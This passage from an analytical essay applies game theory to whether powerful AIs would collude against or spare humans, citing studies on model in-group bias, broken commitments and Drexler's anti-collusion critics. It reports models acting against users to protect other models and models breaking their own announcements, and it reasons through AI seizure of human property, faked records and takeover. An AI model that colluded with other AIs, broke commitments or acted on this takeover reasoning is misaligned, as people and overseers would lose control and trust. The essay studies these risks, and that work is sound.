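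A simpler version of the argument assumes only that AIs can communicate with each other faster and more precisely than with people, not that they can read each other's code or merge. Similarly, a small tribe might try to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers are old enemies, but their envoys meet every day and see the tribe's leaders once a month. By the time one power has considered the tribe's offer, the other has heard about it and made the first power a better one. The powers can end up dividing the tribe's land, even without any loyalty to each other, because they have had many more chances to bargain with each other than with the tribe.

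The history of colonialism only partly supports this. Colonial powers often fought each other, and some Native American nations did much better than others, partly because of which allies they chose. But good alliances usually slowed their losses rather than leaving them better off than before the Europeans came.

### How much humans could hold out for

Game theorists work out which divisions would be stable by finding the core of a cooperative game, which is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by itself. If v(S) is what a group S can get on its own, a division of the total is in the core when the members of every group S together receive at least v(S).

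The farmers' neighbour gets nothing in the core because he adds nothing to the harvest. If he got a sack, the two farmers could do better by leaving him out.

Suppose the parties are humans and two AIs, A and B. The table shows what each group can get without the others, first when the AIs leave human property alone and then when they can seize it.

| Group | No seizure | Seizure possible |
|---|---|---|
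| A alone, or B alone | 40 | 40 |
| Humans alone | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 100 | 101 |
| Humans with either AI | 42 | 42 |
| All three | 103 | 103 |
| What humans can get in the core | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 |

Without seizure, humans can't get more than 3, because A and B can make 100 without them and would reject any deal that gave the two of them less. Humans won't accept less than 1, which they can make alone. They could get any amount from 1 to 3. A and B might get 50 each and humans 3, or A and B might get 51 each and humans 1, in which case humans gain nothing from cooperating. Humans can end up with this little even if the AIs aren't hostile, because they add little to what the AIs can make together.

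If the AIs can seize what humans hold, the humans' no-interaction baseline is still 1, but their disagreement point falls to 0. The humans might then have to accept half a unit and be worse off than if the AIs had never existed. A rule like Gauthier's proviso would restore the original range, but the AIs would need a reason to accept it.

### Could humans split the AIs?

Humans would be in a much stronger position if two AIs, A and B, were rivals and human help decided which of them won. Suppose any two of the three parties can take 20 units and leave the third with nothing, and no party can get anything alone. If A and B take 10 each, humans can offer A 12 and keep 8. B can then offer A 14 and keep 6, and so on. The core is empty because every pair would have to get at least 20, which would require 30 units when only 20 are available. No coalition is safe, so humans have a reasonable chance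 of ending up in the winning one.

But suppose that only A and B can make binding agreements. The humans' offer of 12 is worthless to A, because A can't rely on it. A and B can take all 20, and any split between them is stable. Humans get nothing, although they are still strong enough to decide the contest. If Yudkowsky is right about who can verify whose promises, rivalry between AIs is much less useful to humans than it seems.

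However, AIs may also have trouble trusting each other. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* points out that an AI's values may not take the form of an explicit formula that it can show to others, and that it might lie about which code it is running. A program that can copy itself may also escape punishment for breaking an agreement more easily than a person could. Two AIs building a shared successor may each try to tilt it in their own favour. According to the post, AIs of roughly human intelligence are unlikely to cooperate this closely, which might give people time to include some of their own values in the bargain.

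Humans could profit from the AIs' distrust. In the example without seizure, suppose A and B don't trust each other, so together they make only the 80 they would make separately. With human courts to enforce their contracts, all three can still make 103, so humans can get as much as 23 instead of 3. Humans would keep this advantage only until the AIs found another way to enforce their agreements.

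The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed ways to make collusion harder. In the post's account, developers would have several different AIs propose answers and others criticise them. The AIs would keep no memory from one task to the next and would learn only what each task required. A single honest critic could expose a deception. If each of ten critics had a 90 per cent chance of going along with it, and they decided independently, all ten would do so only about 35 per cent of the time. But ten copies of the same model would probably all make the same choice. The post estimates a 50 per cent chance that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to find a more stable solution, but warns that ordinary developers may not be willing to pay for them.

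Another reply is that many AIs will probably care about people at least a little, and might cooperate to protect human interests because they share that concern. Suppose each of twenty AIs values a unit in human hands at 0.06 of a unit in its own. An AI that took a unit from humans for itself would gain 0.94. But if all twenty took a unit and split it equally, each would gain 0.05 and lose 0.06. They would all do better under an agreement to leave humans alone, so their skill at making agreements would protect people. In Mohseni's model, by contrast, a fully independent AI needs a high degree of concern before it leaves humans enough.

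This is the most hopeful reply, but it depends on what the AIs have in common. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* describes a world of many AIs whose goals are all slightly mistaken versions of human values. If the mistakes were unrelated, they would tend to cancel out when the AIs reached a compromise. The post considers that assumption wildly optimistic. Developers train AIs in similar ways on similar data, so the AIs may well share mistakes, and a compromise would preserve them.

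### Do models favour other AIs?

Researchers have hardly studied how language models form coalitions, as *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes. But they have tested whether models favour AIs over people in other ways.

Laurito and colleagues, in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), had language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the same five models served as writers and judges. The model judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. The researchers warned that AIs making economic decisions might discriminate against humans in general.

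*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model preferred its own writing. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted, which could be chance. The test would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points. The models therefore seem to share a taste in prose rather than favour their own work. This shared taste could put people at a disadvantage whichever company's model they dealt with. But a person can get around it by asking an AI to write the description, so the experiment does not show that models prefer AIs to people as partners.

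In other experiments, researchers tell models who they are dealing with. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the participants were unlabelled, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 17.4 per cent when the participants were labelled as AI assistants "like you". When they were labelled as human, it was 11.8 per cent, not significantly different from the unlabelled result.

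The models reacted in much the same way to arbitrary groups. Models assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4 per cent of the time and a wrong Green majority only 4.2 per cent of the time. So the models seem to favour whatever group they have just been told they belong to. They also resisted humans less than they resisted Group Green. Asking them to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects.

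*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted against its users' goals to protect another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A general aversion to harm should protect humans too, but solidarity among AIs might not. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by putting a human in the other model's place.

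Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, found the opposite bias. They asked 24 models for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as by taking over a rival's position. Each request came in two versions, one from a human and one from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of a refusal were 2.0 to 2.2 times as high when the user claimed to be an AI agent. For requests that shifted no power, they were 1.4 times as high. More capable models showed a stronger bias against AI agents on the power-shifting requests.

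This is good evidence that current models don't simply side with other AIs. But the models tested had nothing to gain by helping, and each answered a single message without reasoning first. A model that refuses to help an AI stranger might still join a coalition that advanced its own goal.

The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) got conflicting results when they asked models directly whom they trusted and when they showed them examples of how human experts and algorithmic agents had performed. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. The models' willingness to cooperate changed significantly when the researchers told them they were playing against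 themselves rather than "another AI agent".

### Do models keep their agreements?

A coalition of AIs also needs members that keep their agreements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, each played once. Each model saw its own public announcement and those of the other players, then chose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements 56.6 per cent of the time. They did so more often when it would benefit them without hurting the group (72.9 per cent) than when it would benefit them but hurt the group (38.4 per cent).

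These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had never chosen to make. The models were also instructed to maximise their own payoff and would never meet the other players again. Under these conditions it is easy to argue, as Hobbes's Foole does, that breaking a promise for one's own benefit can be rational.

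In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three newer models make their own announcements, in groups of five that played for ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game but broke 61.9 per cent in another, and Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6 per cent in one game. Breaking an announcement could also leave everyone better off. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama models usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

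Repetition sometimes made the models more honest. In the same dining game, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6 per cent in the second, though the rate later rose to between 12 and 28 per cent. But in groups that mixed different models, some treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk, so some earned less than others from the first round, and the gap was still there after ten rounds. AIs from different companies may therefore find it harder to form a coalition than copies of one model.

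Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) show in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that enforcement can help. Two copies of a model had to cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each started with chips that the other lacked, so they could promise to supply chips for some of each other's moves. When nothing enforced these promises, the six models failed to keep them 32 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model. Some failures happened because a player had run out of chips.

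The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts that a computer program carried out. The players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone but the other needed help, contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's.

A contractarian would not expect the stronger player to give so much help for so little in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may not have worked out how to exploit their position and settled for balanced terms. If so, more capable models might demand better terms for themselves. The terms were already much less balanced when players negotiated over points instead of squares. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player was promised any points.

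## Does a powerful agent have selfish reasons to spare the weak?

An AI that could take everything people have might still do better by taking less, even if it cares about no one. People might remain useful to it, so it would lose something by ruining them. Or it might fear that it will one day meet something stronger than itself, and want a record of having treated the weak well.

### Why a thief might leave something behind

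In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies economists' findings about bandits and dictators to AI. He imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants only to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. The AI will buy the zinc if people can punish theft severely and would lose less by punishing the theft than by leaving it unpunished.

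Thompson then takes away people's protections one at a time. Suppose no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move some of their production between them. An AI that steals everything this year will lose much of next year's zinc to a rival that steals less. The AIs therefore compete by taking less, which Thompson calls a "market for theft".

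Let S be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year if it takes only part. If zinc next year is worth d times as much to the AI as zinc now, taking part is at least as good when

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d), or d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI will hold back as long as d is at least one half.

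The same condition applies if a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. If the AI takes everything people mine, they have little reason to go on mining, so its income falls. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Thompson says such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce. As long as they are productive, it will tax them instead of robbing them. It might even limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, because people who trusted the limit would mine more.

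In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it doesn't care what people produce later. People know that it would steal any surplus, so they mine only enough zinc for themselves. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to it and the best alternative use of its time is worth 6. It will pay as long as waiting for delivery lowers the zinc's value to it by no more than 40 per cent. Otherwise it will leave people alone with very little. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

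Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI cares little about the future. He expects the AI to care about the future, because an AI with backup copies has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against building AI with short-term preferences, since it would have more reason to plunder if it became powerful. Some researchers recommend such preferences because they might make AI less likely to seek power or resist shutdown.

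### What the AI would want people for

Thompson gives a good reply to the claim that an AI's power and indifference are enough to guarantee disaster, but the protection he describes is modest. He accepts that the AI might enslave people, and argues that a rational slave owner would have reason to avoid cruelty that reduced its slaves' output. This is close to the slave contract that James Buchanan described.

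The argument about payment in advance also assumes that the AI can't force people to work. In the model it can only buy from them, steal from them or leave them alone, but slave owners have usually made people work by force. If the AI does pay, people get the full benefit of trade, so by the model's payoffs they do better than under the ruler who taxes them. It is therefore odd that Thompson calls this the bleaker case.

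The AI would also be interested only in people who produce more than they consume. It would feed the miners, and probably their children, who will mine later. It would have no reason to feed someone who could never work, so the Vulnerability Objection applies here too.

Above all, every case assumes that people produce something the AI wants. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, but that argument faces Mohseni's objection that people's output must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they use.

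Patience makes this problem worse. Suppose people pay the AI 6 a year in tax, but machines using the same land and energy would yield 8 a year, starting next year, for a single payment of 20 now. If the AI's discount factor d is 0.5, the extra 2 a year is worth only 2 today, so the AI keeps the people. If d is 0.95, the extra income is worth 38, so it replaces them. A long-lived AI has more reason not to plunder people, but also more reason to invest in replacing them.

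### Would an AI keep its promises?

People might try to protect themselves by making a deal with the AI while they can still shut it down. They would let it become a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to use part of its resources to give them a good future. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the AI would break this promise.

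Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would value keeping promises for its own sake. Humans evolved among people they dealt with again and again, so a good reputation was useful. Natural selection could more easily give them a general dislike of cheating than an ability to keep only the promises that benefited them. That is why people sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. Yudkowsky and Soares think training is unlikely to give AI the same instinct. They add that people often break their word when they become much stronger than the other side, as Europeans did when they broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

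A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it. An earlier version might sincerely want to keep the deal, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare the later version to an adult, who doesn't usually feel bound by promises he made at age four.

They may be too pessimistic about training, since developers can reward honesty and test for it. But people would still need to know whether the training had worked. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to a man buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to him and a broken one is worth nothing, so if he can't tell them apart, he should buy only if at least 80 per cent of the cars on offer work. If the dealers can see that he knows nothing about cars, his chances are worse, because even a dealer who is honest with mechanics may sell him a broken one. Similarly, an AI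 might keep its promises only to people who could tell whether it meant them.

Other AIs might be able to tell whether an AI will cooperate. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote programs that could read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Humans can't check whether an AI will cooperate in this way.

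Yudkowsky and Soares don't think any of this entitles people to cheat AIs. They object, for example, to users who promise ChatGPT money to get better answers, with no intention of paying.

Thompson's AI keeps its deals to get more zinc, so it doesn't need honour. People would most need its promises once they had nothing left to offer, but they would then have the least reason to rely on them.

### Fear of someone stronger

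An AI with no use for people might still care how others would treat it. In *On Master and Slave*, the Roman philosopher Seneca advised slave owners, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He thought slaves and masters shared the same nature, but he also appealed to the masters' own interests. He had seen the man who once sold Callistus as a slave waiting at Callistus's door and being turned away while others went in. To a master who objected that he had no master himself, Seneca replied that the man was still young and might yet have one.

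In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) recalled that the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed much the same rule, the "Meta-Golden Rule", in the 1960s. Vinge thought it might be part of the ethics of a world with superhuman minds, but he admitted most of his friends didn't believe in it because its game-theoretic payoff was "so hard to articulate".

The payoff is clearer in an imagined line of agents, each of whom meets a weaker agent and later a stronger one. An agent can gain 1 by exploiting the weaker one, who then loses 2. If they all exploit, an agent in the middle of the line gains 1 and later loses 2, a net loss of 1. Such agents would do better if everyone spared those who had spared the agent weaker than themselves, and exploited those who had not. Under that rule, an agent who exploits the weak gains 1 now but loses 2 later. Similarly, Heath's workers supported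 only elders who had supported their own elders.

An agent should follow the rule if it thinks the chance of meeting someone stronger is more than one half. But this assumes that others follow it too. If everyone else exploits the weak regardless of how the weak have behaved, an agent gains nothing by sparing them.

Even if AIs followed this rule, it might not protect humans. The rule lets the strong exploit anyone who has exploited the weak, and humans exploit weaker animals, for example by keeping hens in cages. An AI could treat people in much the same way without breaking the rule.

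### Aliens, simulators and the cosmic host

Some writers on AI safety recommend a policy they call "preserve progenitors", in which an AI keeps its makers alive in case it has to deal with other advanced beings, such as aliens or AIs built by aliens. According to the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, rapidly expanding civilisations may exist even though their light hasn't reached Earth yet. If these beings learned that the AI had destroyed its makers, they might attack it or consider it too dangerous to trade with. Killing everyone would also be irreversible, so an AI that didn't know what other beings would want could keep its options open by waiting.

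In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general account of who these others might be. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could include distant civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or simulators running our world on a computer. Bostrom thinks that a cosmic host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and partly because we may be living in a simulation. Its members might have norms, which weaker newcomers would then have both moral and selfish reasons to respect.

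Even an AI that had conquered the Earth would have a reason to be careful, because it might be in a simulation. The simulators might be testing how it treats the weak, and might shut it down if it failed.

However, an AI would have to guess what the host wanted, and the host might not want it to spare humans. Bostrom warns against caring only about humans and other life on Earth. He also considers a host consisting mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs usually ended up with the same goal, the host might prefer another AI like them to one that served humans. Simulators might even be looking for the most ruthless AI.

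*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) lists the five assumptions that Bostrom's argument depends on. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of these preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 3 per cent. The post also notes that advanced civilisations might be indifferent to what happens elsewhere, or might hide from everyone else.

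### How much would restraint be worth?

A simple test shows how much an AI would give up for the sake of its record. Sparing the weak is in its interest if

cost < p × e × v,

where p is the chance of meeting a stronger agent, e is how much a good record raises the chance that this agent will spare it, and v is what it stands to lose. If p is 1 per cent, e is 10 per cent and v is everything the AI has, it should be willing to spend up to 0.1 per cent of its resources.

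A powerful AI could have a selfish reason to spare people if a record of treating the weak well were worth even 0.1 per cent of everything it could obtain. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest might leave people the whole planet while giving up very little. But an AI that hadn't yet left the Earth would be giving up most of what it could reach. Sparing people might also be dangerous. If there were a 0.5 per cent chance that they would build a rival AI that took everything, the expected loss from that risk alone would be five times the value of the good record.

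The effect e can also be zero or negative. If a stronger agent is as likely to reward ruthlessness as restraint, the AI gains nothing by sparing anyone, however likely it is to meet one.

### Three ways of making the decision

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should choose, and their theories give e different meanings. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act will cause. An AI that reasoned this way would spare people for the sake of its record only if a stronger agent might find out and treat it better as a result.

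According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. If an AI spares its makers, that is some evidence that other AIs with similar minds spare weaker beings too. Its choice is therefore good news about how a stronger AI would treat it, even if the stronger AI never learns of that choice. But if the AI believed that ruthless agents were the ones that survived, learning that it was ruthless would be good news.

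According to functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. If a weaker and a stronger AI share that procedure, the weaker one can't decide to exploit those below it without the stronger one also deciding to exploit the weaker one. This is the best argument for Good's rule, and it doesn't require any agent to check how another has behaved. But the two AIs must reason in much the same way, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that civilisations with very different origins may not. The stronger AI may also see its situation as different from the weaker one's if it knows that nobody is above it.

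### What the strongest agent would do

Seneca's reply works only on masters who might one day have a master themselves. As an AI explored more of the universe without finding anyone stronger, its estimate of p would fall. If p fell from 1 to 0.01 per cent, the most it would devote to its record would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent of its resources. Bostrom similarly notes that some selfish reasons for following cosmic norms depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may no longer have. An AI could never completely rule out simulators, but it might have no idea what they wanted.

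Updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned its own situation. An AI that did this might go on sparing the weak even after learning that it was the strongest agent, much as Rawls's parties choose principles before they know their own place. But Hobbes's Foole would ask why it should keep to that policy once it knew it had nothing to fear. The answer depends on accepting a particular view of rationality, as it does for Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

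A stronger agent might also be able to read the AI's code, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to do with each other. It would then see that the AI had spared people out of fear, and would learn nothing more from the AI's record. The AI might refuse to show its code to a stranger who could exploit it, and then its record could still help. But giving up 0.1 per cent of its resources wouldn't prove much about its character. If sparing people takes fewer resources, the AI is more likely to do it, but others will learn less from the fact that it did.

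The AI could fake its record too. It might kill everyone and invent evidence that they were thriving, or alter their brains so that they always seemed content. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that distant civilisations may be able to verify only what happens at the borders between them. People would live deep inside the AI's territory, where those civilisations might be unable to check how it treated them.

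Even an honest record might not require much kindness. Suppose that letting everyone live well brings the AI a benefit worth 0.1 per cent of its resources, and that keeping a few thousand people in captivity brings nine tenths of that benefit while using almost no resources. The AI would then give up at most another 0.01 per cent to treat everyone well. If treating everyone well took more than that, the AI would keep the few thousand and have no selfish reason to do anything for the rest. Those it kept would be like Bob's dog Rosko, whom Jane refrains from kicking only because of what she owes Bob.
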